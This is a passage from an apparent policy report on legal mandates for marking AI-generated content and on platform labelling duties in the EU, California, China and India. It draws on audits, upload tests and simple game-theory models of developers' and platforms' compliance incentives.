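The 1992 Act named a copy-control system and let an official certify alternatives. That approach is a better starting point, provided the official can also update the list of covered products. Otherwise, a mandate for image generators and social networks could miss whatever people use next, as the recorder mandate missed the Rio MP3 player.

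If a law doesn't name a standard, much depends on who must agree before one qualifies. Platforms could more easily block a standard if the law required their consent than if it recognised what developers and camera makers already use. California's reference to "widely adopted specifications" is closer to the second approach, and India's safe-harbour condition does not depend on industry consensus. Section 512(i) also set no deadline and left services' immunity intact while nobody agreed. A legislature that wants an industry to write its own standard can discourage delay by setting a date after which the immunity lapses or a regulator's choice applies.

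## Marking duties on AI developers and how developers responded

Unlike US copyright law, the EU's AI Act set a deadline. Since 2 August 2026, it has required developers to mark the content their systems generate, whether or not the industry has agreed on a common standard. Most large developers were already marking images by then, but few were marking text, so images and text provide different evidence about the mandate's effect.

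### Image generators in 2025

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) provide the best baseline in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, an audit of 50 image generators. They chose ten companies with their own models, 30 other products from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten tools on Hugging Face, a site where people share and run AI models. They asked each system for a neutral picture, "A PhD student", and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's.

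They then read each image's metadata and ran C2PA's checker and two watermark detectors, one from Google and one for an open-source watermark that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use in some of their models. They also searched each system's documentation and any public code for mentions of marking.

| Type of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Mark on only some images | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
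| Company using its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Product using another company's model through an API | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tool on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Own-brand product that does not name its model | 15 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 14 | 5 | 9 |

Rijsbosch and colleagues count 19 systems, or 38%, as having adequate machine-readable marks. That count is generous, because five of the 19 marked only some of their images and another six relied on unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit or delete. Midjourney was one of those six, so the audit is consistent with Katz's finding that Midjourney embedded no signed manifest in August 2026.

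Nine systems, or 18%, put a visible label on the deepfake. All nine labelled every image, not just deepfakes, and five let users remove the label, sometimes by paying. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 8%, which matches the four systems whose label users could not remove.

The company running a product often decided whether an image carried a mark, so images from the same developer's models could be marked in one place and unmarked in another. Stability AI watermarked images in its own web tool, but the audit found no mark on images from its models' pages on Hugging Face. Mistral's Le Chat attached signed metadata to images from a Black Forest Labs model, while several other products built on Black Forest Labs models attached nothing.

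The audit may have missed some private watermarks. Meta, for example, says it uses an invisible watermark but had not released a detector for it.

### OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's text watermark and detector had been ready for about a year, but that the company was divided over releasing them. The Verge's summary, *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, describes a conflict between acting responsibly and protecting revenue. According to the Journal, nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed said they would use the product less if it added watermarks and a rival did not.

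Fábrega and colleagues describe the survey as being about users giving up ChatGPT, but the answers were about using it less, which is a milder response. The question also covered only the case in which ChatGPT marked its text and a rival did not, so the answers do not show how many users would leave if every major developer marked its text.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the outputs in a form that software can read, so that others can detect that AI made or altered them. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A text watermark that fails after heavy editing may therefore comply if nothing better is feasible.

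The duty does not apply to systems that only assist with editing and do not substantially change the user's material, or to systems that the law authorises for detecting or preventing crime. Article 50(4) separately requires anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. It also requires disclosure of AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

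Article 50(2) applies to systems, not to the models inside them, so a company that builds an app around another company's model is responsible for marking the app's output. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that this may put the burden on small app makers, although the model's developer is better placed to embed a robust mark. Open-source systems are not exempt. The Act also applies to foreign companies whose systems are available in the EU, which matters because only three of the 40 audited products outside Hugging Face came from companies in EU countries.

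Systems already on the EU market on 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The percentage becomes the larger figure once turnover passes

€15 million / 0.03 = €500 million

For small and medium-sized companies, the Act applies the lower of the two amounts instead. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks a fine of at most €300,000.

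Enforcement has barely begun. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), reports that Poland's AI office opened on 28 October as the first fully established national enforcer in the EU. The office can inspect companies, fine them and order them to stop using a system. The EU was still drafting common technical standards for marks and detectors when the December deadline passed.

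### The code of practice and its signatories

Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. Six independent experts led the drafting, which included three rounds of consultation (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The Commission released the final text on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duty began (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*).

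This process avoided a deadlock like the one over standard technical measures in US copyright law. The AI Act's marking duty would have started on 2 August even if the talks had failed, so developers had little to gain from stalling.

The first draft asked developers to combine several marking techniques because no single one was enough, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later judged the final code adequate for showing compliance. Companies that sign can rely on the code's measures throughout the EU. The European Commission explains that other companies must show that their own measures are adequate, and that different national authorities will assess them individually. Signing therefore makes compliance easier to prove, but it does not give immunity to a company that fails to mark its output.

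By 18 November the European Commission had listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for developers and 219 the section for organisations that use AI systems, including some that had signed both.

- The signatories of the developers' section include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.
- The November list does not include Adobe, Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, DeepSeek, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI or xAI.

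Of the ten companies in the 2025 audit that offered image generators based on their own models, only Google and OpenAI were on the list as signatories to the code's developers' section. None of the 15 companies behind the own-brand products had signed that section, and these products were among the least likely to carry marks.

A company's signature on the code is still a poor guide to whether it marks its output. Adobe was already attaching cryptographically signed metadata in 2025. Apple and ElevenLabs are working with Google on SynthID, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026). Some signatories, however, sell marking or detection tools and may have no marking duty themselves. Companies that have not signed remain subject to Article 50.

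### California's narrower duty

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers generative AI systems with more than one million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start date from January to 2 August 2026, the same day the EU's marking duties start. Developers must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate, identifying the developer, the system and its version, and the time of creation. They must also offer users the option of a visible label and provide a free public tool that detects content generated by their systems. The Act does not require marks on text.

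California's law partly addresses the loss of marks when one company builds a product on another's model. A developer that licenses its system must contractually require the licensee to keep the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The EU places its duty directly on the company offering the product, while California also makes the developer enforce the requirement on its licensees.

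The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation. Counted by days alone, a full year would cost

$5,000 × 365 ≈ $1.8 million

For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. California's penalty could matter to a company that barely passes the user threshold, but a large developer could easily afford it. A large developer would more likely comply to avoid a public lawsuit by the state, or because it has to mark the same files for the EU anyway.

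### What developers deployed

Anthropic made the broadest change to text, announcing in *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) that future Claude models would watermark their text. The watermark uses a version of SynthID's text method, which, like OpenAI's textGrain, hides the signal in the choice of words. A translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose all the words in the translation. If Claude only corrects the grammar, it may change too few words for a detector to find the watermark.

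Anthropic later added the watermark to older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The marks apply worldwide, in Anthropic's own products and in supported models offered through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On six older models, the watermark may become unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words. Claude also attaches signed metadata to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images.

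OpenAI took a more limited approach to text. Its October rollout of watermarking covers eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, on every subscription plan. API customers anywhere can turn on the watermark for selected models, but it is off by default. OpenAI told users that it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*), and it has not said whether it ever will (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*).

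Rijo also reports detection rates by length and subject, at the same 1% false-positive rate as OpenAI's language tests. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of those twice as long. Detection was much lower in mathematics. Detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed. A student who rewrites an essay could therefore often escape detection, even if the developer has fully complied.

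OpenAI's marks on other media are more extensive than its text marks and came earlier. It has attached signed metadata to images since 2024 and added SynthID in May 2026, including to images made through its API. It extended SynthID to supported audio on 31 July, two days before the EU duty began. OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a guide for customers, says these marks are embedded in the output, so a company using the API can keep them without further investment. To mark text, the company would have to know about the option and turn it on.

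Google had a head start because it developed SynthID. By 2024 it had tested the text watermark on some live traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in users' ratings. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has since built SynthID into Gemini's production systems and published an open-source version for text. The United Nations University (UNU) notes that Google has to mark text, images, audio and video because Gemini produces all four, whereas Anthropic's duty is narrower.

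Meta began labelling AI images on its platforms in 2024 and adds C2PA metadata to images from its own tools. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) also mentions a research demonstration of a tool for detecting images made with Meta AI. Meta and Google signed the code but warned that too many labels could confuse people and that the rules add regulatory complexity.

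Detectors are less widely available than marks. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer public tools for checking files but restrict their text detectors. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations, while Anthropic's private preview is open to groups such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and educational organisations. This split resembles California's law, which requires public detection tools for images, video and audio but not for text. OpenAI instead cites the risk of false positives and missed watermarks, which is also a credible reason given its test results.

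### How much of the change the law explains

Text watermarking provides the strongest evidence that the mandate changed behaviour. OpenAI held back a text watermark for years, then turned one on by default only where the law required it. Its products and technology are the same elsewhere, so a general change of mind about watermarks cannot explain the difference. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* also presents the rollout as a response to the AI Act.

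Anthropic likewise says it applies its text watermark globally because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region, and that it will continue to evaluate other approaches. Users outside the EU therefore get the watermark largely as a side effect, and could stop getting it if Anthropic finds a reliable way to separate them. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users cannot turn the watermark off. The watermark first appeared in a help-centre update, without a product launch, which the firm takes as a sign that Anthropic added it for compliance.

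The mandate explains much less about images. Eight of the ten companies with their own image models already marked their output in the 2025 audit. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest several commercial motives:

- Developers want to keep synthetic images out of their training data.
- Many also run social networks or search engines, which benefit from being able to recognise AI images.
- Marks may help large platforms meet their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act to reduce risks from harmful content.

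Developers may also have marked some content early to prepare for the law. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, two years before the marking duty began, so the 2025 audit covers a period when the duty did not yet apply but developers already faced legal pressure. California's start date makes it even harder to tell which law influenced the marking of images and audio, but it does not affect the evidence on text, which only the EU duty covers.

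Marking also became easier during this period. Google published its text watermark and shared SynthID with other developers, so a company no longer had to invent its own. This may have helped Anthropic act within days of the EU deadline, but it cannot explain why OpenAI turned its watermark on in the EU and left it off by default elsewhere.

Developers may also have worried less about losing customers once their main rivals had signed the same code. In August, some users complained that watermarks made AI writing worse, a claim that experts rejected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Dissatisfied users in the EU could still switch products, but no major signatory openly refused to mark its text.

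Most of the evidence since August comes from developers' own accounts of what they have deployed. Repeating the 2025 audit would be a better test, and Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their detection software. An audit before December would have included older systems that could still legally leave their output unmarked. Text is harder to audit than images because outsiders need each developer's permission to use its detector.

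### A game between two developers

A variant of the game between two online merchants shows how large a penalty must be to persuade competing developers to mark their output. Suppose marking costs a developer 1, and it loses another 3 in sales to its rival if the rival does not mark. The table lists developer 1's result first.

| No penalty | Developer 2 does not mark | Developer 2 marks |
|---|---|---|
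| Developer 1 does not mark | 0, 0 | 3, −4 |
| Developer 1 marks | −4, 3 | −1, −1 |

Neither developer marks its output, because each does better without marks whatever the other does. If both did, each would lose 1, since the benefits of marking go to viewers and impersonated people. The developers therefore have no commercial reason to want a joint agreement, unlike the merchants, who would both have gained from adopting together.

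Now suppose a regulator penalises developers that leave their output unmarked. Let P be the expected penalty, which is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. If the rival does not mark, a developer gets −4 by marking and −P by not marking. If the rival does mark, it gets −1 by marking and 3 − P by not marking. In both cases it marks only if

P > 4

With an expected penalty of 5, the results become:

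| Expected penalty of 5 | Developer 2 does not mark | Developer 2 marks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 does not mark | −5, −5 | −2, −4 |
| Developer 1 marks | −4, −2 | −1, −1 |

Both now mark. Their total cost is 2, so this is worthwhile for society only if viewers and others gain more than 2.

An open-weight model that escapes the penalty changes the result. Suppose it takes a further 2 in sales from any developer that marks. Marking now brings −6 against an unmarked rival and −3 against a marked one, while the results of not marking stay the same. A developer therefore marks only if

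P > 6

The expected penalty of 5 is no longer enough to make both developers mark their content. Raising it to 7 would be enough, but each would still lose 2 in sales to a product without marks. A larger penalty can restore compliance at the regulated companies without bringing back the users who left, so the share of all AI content that carries marks may still fall short.

More generally, if marking costs c, a developer loses d to a regulated rival and w to an unregulated one, the condition is

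P > c + d + w

Real developers can reduce these losses by marking only where they have to. Suppose a company earns 25% of its worldwide turnover in the EU and sees a 20% chance of the maximum fine. Its expected fine is

0.20 × 3% = 0.6% of worldwide turnover

If a developer marks only in the EU, that fine outweighs the loss of up to 2.4% of its EU sales, even if every lost sale is pure profit. If it marks everywhere, the fine outweighs the loss of only up to 0.6% of all its sales. The percentages are invented, but they show why OpenAI had reason to confine its default text watermark to the EU. They also suggest that a fine alone may be too weak, because if only a tenth of the users who threatened to use ChatGPT less stopped using it altogether, the company would lose about 3% of its users.

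The power to take a system off the market is a stronger threat than the fine. In the same example, a 5% chance of losing all EU sales for a year would cost an expected 1.25% of worldwide turnover, twice the expected fine. This may help explain why large developers comply with a duty whose fines they could afford.

Restricting access to text detectors also lowers the threshold. A student has less reason to leave a service that marks its text if a teacher cannot run the essay through a detector, so d and w fall.

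For a small app maker, the expected fine may be less than the cost of adding a mark. A company with a turnover of €10 million that sees a 1% chance of the maximum fine expects to pay only €3,000. Raising the maximum would help little if regulators rarely check such apps. Having the model's developer turn marks on by default, as OpenAI does for images made through its API, may be more effective because the app maker then only has to leave the mark in place.

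## Duties on platforms to read, keep and show provenance marks

Most people come across AI-generated pictures and videos on social networks or in search results rather than in the tools that made them. A provenance mark does little for these viewers unless the platform keeps it, reads it and shows them the result. Similarly, a chip card was no safer than a magnetic-stripe card at a shop whose terminal couldn't read chips.

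A failure at any of these steps undoes the work before it. Suppose 80% of AI images reach a platform with a mark, the platform recognises 65% of those, and it puts 60% of its labels where viewers see them without clicking. The share of AI images with a label in plain view is then

0.80 × 0.65 × 0.60 ≈ 31%

The 80% is invented. The other two figures match measurements from August and September 2026, although the 60% is for Instagram alone.

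### Upload tests

Testers can post content they know to be AI-generated and see whether a label appears. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a small test. Reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it carried signed metadata, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, which was in a description they had to click to open and read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. One clip is too few to estimate how often platforms label AI content, but the loss of metadata on all eight suggests that their software routinely discarded it.

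Several of these companies had helped run the standard or promised to use it. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sit on C2PA's steering committee. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video.

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, published a larger test in October 2025. It shared 516 posts containing AI images and videos across five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labelled content from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos.

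In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than in October.

IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, attributes many of the remaining failures to incompatible formats. Meta AI recorded the use of AI in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google recorded it in C2PA manifests that followed different versions of the specification. Instagram seemed to read only the photo metadata and LinkedIn only the manifests. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's version. LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore each recognised content from two of the three developers, which fits their equal scores of 67%.

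IPTC recommends that developers record the information in both places. IPTC maintains the photo metadata format, so it has an interest in the advice, but following it would probably take developers little work.

The most recent upload test is by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*. On 21 September 2026 they asked ten AI tools for photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the 17 resulting files on up to four platforms and checked for automatic labels 24 hours later. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Two of the files, both from the video company Luma, carried only a visible watermark. Without them, the platforms labelled

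34 / 52 ≈ 65%

of uploads that had a machine-readable mark when they left the generator.

| Platform | Indicator, October 2025 | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | – | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | – | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 55% | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | Own tool only | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
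| X | Not tested | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | – | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |

Instagram's labelling probably improved between March and September, although the samples differ too much for the table to show a precise trend. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools in March, and all five uploads from the same three companies' tools in September.

Whether a file got a label still depended on both the tool and the platform. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini, but they labelled only one of seven uploads from Kling AI. TikTok failed to label both OpenAI files, even though they carried signed metadata and a SynthID watermark. X missed content from Meta AI and from CapCut, TikTok's sister app. YouTube missed a video from Grok, the AI model built into X.

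Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts to see which marks had survived. The platforms had removed most of the original metadata, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise files from those companies, which is consistent with the watermarks surviving processing. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, where another platform could read it.

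### Labels on posts in circulation

Upload tests use files straight from a generator, but someone who wants to deceive may remove the marks before posting. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026. Most came from searches for risky topics such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and the rest from searches for AI-related keywords. Three researchers checked a random sample of 500 posts, stratified by platform and keyword type, for signs of AI and for deepfakes as defined in the European Commission's guidelines.

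The researchers found 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts on risky topics, and the platforms had labelled only 14 of them, or 33%. This estimate is rough because there are so few cases. If they are treated as a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 20% to 48%. The true rate could also lie outside that range, because the researchers counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs and so probably missed the most convincing fakes.

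Labels were much more common on AI content that the researchers found through AI keywords. People who write "madewithai" under a video are presumably more willing to disclose that they used AI and have less reason to strip the video's provenance marks. Automatic labelling therefore works best on content whose makers are not trying to hide their use of AI.

Platforms seem to rely less on creators to label AI content than they did before. In 2025 the research group AI Forensics found that creators had applied most of the labels on Instagram and TikTok. In the 2026 posts, creators applied 42% of the labels on Instagram and 37% on TikTok. On 27 May 2026, YouTube began automatically labelling synthetic videos that uploaders had not declared, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026). Rijsbosch and colleagues found a sharp rise in labels on YouTube videos uploaded from July onwards, though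 a growing volume of AI video could also explain it.

A label may still be easy to miss. TikTok and X showed all their labels directly on the post, but YouTube did so for only 82% and Instagram for 60%. The rest of their labels appeared in a description that took one or two clicks to open.

Platforms also have commercial reasons to be cautious about labelling. Several studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that people engage less with posts labelled as AI, which is a problem for companies that sell advertising around those posts. Other studies found that labelling some AI content makes viewers more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label. A platform that labels a third of its deepfakes could therefore make the rest more persuasive, although nobody has measured the net effect on a real platform.

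### Expectations under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated content but does not require platforms to read the marks. The Act also exempts people who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity from its duty to disclose them, so that duty does not cover many social media users.

The Digital Services Act partly fills this gap. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections. The Act lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one possible measure but does not require it. The Commission's non-binding 2024 election guidelines also recommend that labels stay attached when users reshare content.

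Each platform sets its own labelling rules. X lets creators label their posts but does not require it, and Instagram requires labels but not on images. Public reporting also gives too little detail to check the results, because the EU's database of moderation decisions has no filter for labelling.

### California's duties on large platforms

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), or AB 853, covers social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and messaging services that let users send content to more than 100 people at once. It applies only to those that had more than 2 million unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months. From 1 January 2027, these platforms must detect standard provenance data in the content they distribute, tell users what it shows, and let them inspect it. They must not knowingly strip the data where keeping it is technically feasible.

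The legislature amended these duties before they began. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2713 on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final text. Under this version a platform must:

- detect whether provenance data is embedded in, attached to or "otherwise associated with" content
- show whether the data or a signature identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a camera or other recording device
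- name the AI system or device where applicable
- let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or as a download

The phrase "otherwise associated with" probably extends the duty to manifests stored online, which a checker finds through a watermark in the picture. The amendment also extends the ban on stripping to files that users download from the platform, where the September audit found most metadata missing.

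AB 853 let a platform meet the inspection duty by offering the content itself for download. Copyright owners privately raised concerns about piracy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026), an analysis for legislators. Because of those concerns, platforms can now offer the provenance data alone, in a format that users cannot easily attach to unrelated content, which also makes forgery harder.

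*California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the new protections as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark". If that refers to AB 2713, it overstates the law, which binds only large platforms and covers only marks that comply or work with "widely adopted specifications issued by an established standards-setting body". A developer's private watermark may not be covered, although watermarks survive uploads better than metadata does.

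The C2PA standard is the obvious candidate, though the law does not name it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that C2PA is a project of the Joint Development Foundation and that its manifests use a container format from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. A platform could still dispute whether C2PA, an industry coalition, is an "established" standards body.

The "knowingly" requirement is easier to meet here than in the federal rule on copyright information, because California does not have to link the removal to infringement. It only has to show that the platform knew it was stripping the data, and a company that has read the published audits would find that difficult to deny.

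### Matching developers' marks to platforms' readers

Under California's original rules, developers could embed provenance marks in any format, but platforms only had to read standard ones. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the law covering developers, warned that platforms might never pass on marks in newer formats, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

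SB 1000, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 2713, now requires developers' marks to comply or work with "widely recognized industry standards" (CalMatters, 2026). That wording is looser than the test for platforms. A private watermark that most of the industry recognised might satisfy the developer's duty even if it did not come from a standards-setting body, and platforms could then ignore it.

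SB 1000 took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that it removed the law's threshold of one million monthly users, so the marking duty now reaches small developers whose systems are publicly accessible in California. Developers no longer have to offer users a visible label. A developer that learns a customer has disabled the marks has 72 hours to end the customer's licence or send a formal notice to fix the problem.

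### California's penalties

Platforms and camera makers face the same penalty as developers of $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million for a year of non-compliance. That is about 90 cents per monthly user for a platform just above the threshold of 2 million users, and less than a tenth of a cent for one with 2 billion.

The cost could be much higher if courts treated every stripped file as a separate violation, which the text neither requires nor rules out. A platform that stripped 10,000 marked files would then owe

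10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million

Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for the penalty. Someone who loses money to a deepfake after a platform removed the deepfake's provenance mark gets nothing under this law, so the law is a mandate rather than a liability shift.

Courts may also limit what the state can require. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that legal proceedings have blocked two California laws on election deepfakes, including one that required platforms to remove or label them. AB 853 may be easier to defend because it mainly requires platforms to pass on information that a file already carries, without judging whether the content is deceptive.

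### Model-hosting sites and cameras

AB 853 is also meant to limit displacement to open-weight models. From January 2027, a site that offers AI source code or model weights for download must not knowingly make available a system that does not place the required marks. This could greatly affect sites such as Hugging Face, where most of the image tools in the 2025 audit added no mark.

The ban has several weaknesses:

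- A site has to know that a system does not mark its output, and the law does not explicitly require it to test.
- The rule that counts each day as a separate violation does not mention hosting sites, so a site that leaves one model online for a year might owe only $5,000.
- Anyone who downloads a compliant system can often remove the code that adds the marks.

The ban is also loosely worded. The marks apply to images, video and audio, but the ban refers to generative AI systems in general, including those that produce only text. A court would probably not read the ban as covering the hosting of text models that are not required to mark anything.

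Camera makers' duties begin last. Devices first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 must mark their recordings by default but give the user a choice. The mark must include the manufacturer, the device and the time of capture. The duty applies only where marking is technically feasible and complies with widely adopted specifications. It also covers phones and voice recorders, so Apple would probably have to start marking photographs taken with new iPhones.

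The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the scheme as a three-step plan to label AI content "fake", label much real content "real", and show both labels online. The camera rule addresses the bootstrapping problem, because an unmarked picture becomes more suspicious as marks become common on genuine pictures. The change will be slow, since people keep phones and cameras for years and the law does not require updates to devices they already own.

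### China's three levels of certainty

California's platforms can ignore a file that has no standard mark. China requires them to look further. Its Measures for Labelling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025 and apply to services that distribute online content, without a minimum number of users. A platform must check each file's metadata and choose a label according to the evidence:

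| Evidence | What the label tells viewers |
|---|---|
| The metadata identifies the content as synthetic | The content is AI-generated |
| The metadata has no such mark, but the user declares the content synthetic | The content may be AI-generated |
| There is neither a mark nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

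In all three cases the platform must also add its own record, including its name or code and a number for the content, to the file's metadata. A later platform can then read that record even if the developer never added a mark. In the September audit, only TikTok consistently did something similar.

The measures require platforms to offer a labelling function and remind users to declare synthetic content. They also ban people from maliciously deleting, forging or hiding labels, or providing tools to do so. The measures set no fines of their own and leave the authorities to punish violations under other laws.

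Grading the evidence is sensible because a signed statement from a developer deserves more trust than a detector's estimate. It also gives the platform a way to respond when a user has stripped the metadata, a case California leaves out. But the third level depends on detection software, which can raise false alarms.

*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) groups the Chinese measures with a 2024 French bill that would require social networks to detect and label AI images. It argues that such duties can, at least in theory, help courts decide who is responsible when synthetic content causes harm. A platform's record in the file could be evidence of where the content appeared and what the platform knew about it.

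The upload tests by The Washington Post, Indicator, and Rijsbosch and colleagues did not include Douyin, WeChat or other services for the Chinese market, so their results do not show whether platforms there comply.

### India's condition on immunity

India makes labelling a condition of a platform's protection from lawsuits and prosecution. Section 79 of its Information Technology Act shields platforms from liability for what users post, provided they follow the government's due-diligence rules. The government added rules on synthetic content on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later.

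The main duty covers social media services with more than 5 million registered users in India. Before publishing a post, such a service must:

- ask the user to declare whether the content is synthetic
- use suitable technical measures to check the declaration
- label the post clearly if the declaration or the check shows that it is synthetic

A platform that knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act on synthetic content that is unlabelled in breach of the rules is treated as failing its due diligence and can lose its immunity. Services that offer AI tools must also embed lasting metadata where feasible and must not let users remove it. The rules also create pressures beyond labelling, such as a three-hour deadline for obeying an official order to take down unlawful content.

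Platforms cannot avoid this condition by refusing to agree on a standard, as they could under US copyright law, because the government wrote it into the rules.

Of the three laws, India's comes closest to a liability shift. A platform that ignores synthetic content may have to compensate a victim who would otherwise bear the loss. But losing immunity does not by itself make the platform liable. The victim must still bring a valid claim under another law, such as defamation.

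A simple calculation shows how much this weakens the incentive. Suppose a deepfake causes a loss of 100. One victim in ten sues, the court finds in half of those cases that the platform failed in its duty, and the underlying claim then succeeds 40% of the time. The platform's expected cost is

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 100 = 2

The numbers are invented, but each step reduces the loss that reaches the platform. Card issuers avoided these steps by using chargebacks. India's rule partly offsets this difference because immunity also protects platforms from prosecution, and a company may fear a criminal case more than damages.

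Instagram, YouTube and X also operate in India, but Rijsbosch and colleagues designed their audit around EU law and did not test the declarations and checks that India requires.

### Incentives to label too much

The three laws also differ in how they treat a platform that is unsure. Let p be the platform's estimate of the chance that a post is synthetic. Leaving a synthetic post unlabelled has an expected cost M, and wrongly labelling a genuine post costs W, for instance in complaints and lost creators. Labelling is cheaper when

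pM > (1 − p)W, or p > W / (M + W)

If labelling a genuine post is as bad for a platform as missing a synthetic one, the platform labels posts that are more likely synthetic than not. If a law makes a missed label nine times as bad for the platform as a false one, the platform labels any post with more than a 10% chance of being synthetic, even one that is probably genuine. A heavy penalty for missed labels would therefore lead to more false ones, like those Meta once put on edited photographs.

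| | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to a label | A standard mark | A mark, a declaration or detected traces | A declaration or the platform's own check |
| Duty when the mark is missing | None | Look for other evidence | Check the user's declaration |
| Consequence of a breach | $5,000 per violation | Sanctions under other laws | Possible loss of immunity |
| Incentive to over-label | Weak | Stronger, but the label can express doubt | Stronger, but limited by the knowledge requirement |

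In California, a platform faces no penalty when content lacks a provenance mark, so it has no legal reason to guess whether that content is AI-generated. This makes genuine photographs less likely to be falsely labelled, but deepfakes without marks can circulate unlabelled.

The word "suspected" in China's labels makes each false label less damaging, but it may also make platforms more willing to apply one. If the word halves the damage from a false label, from 1 to 0.5, while the damage from a missed label (M) stays at 9, the threshold for labelling a post falls from a 10% chance that it is AI-generated to about 5%. Viewers who see "suspected" on many genuine posts may stop paying attention to it.

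In India, the knowledge requirement lowers M for a platform that checks properly and still misses a fake. It could also give a platform a reason not to look closely, although the duty to verify declarations limits how far it can do this.

According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, YouTube lets creators remove a label that rests only on its new detection system's judgement, but not one based on more reliable signals. An honest photographer can therefore correct a false label without waiting for an appeal, but a dishonest creator can also remove a correct one unless the file still carries a provenance mark.

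## What a liability shift for AI-generated media would look like

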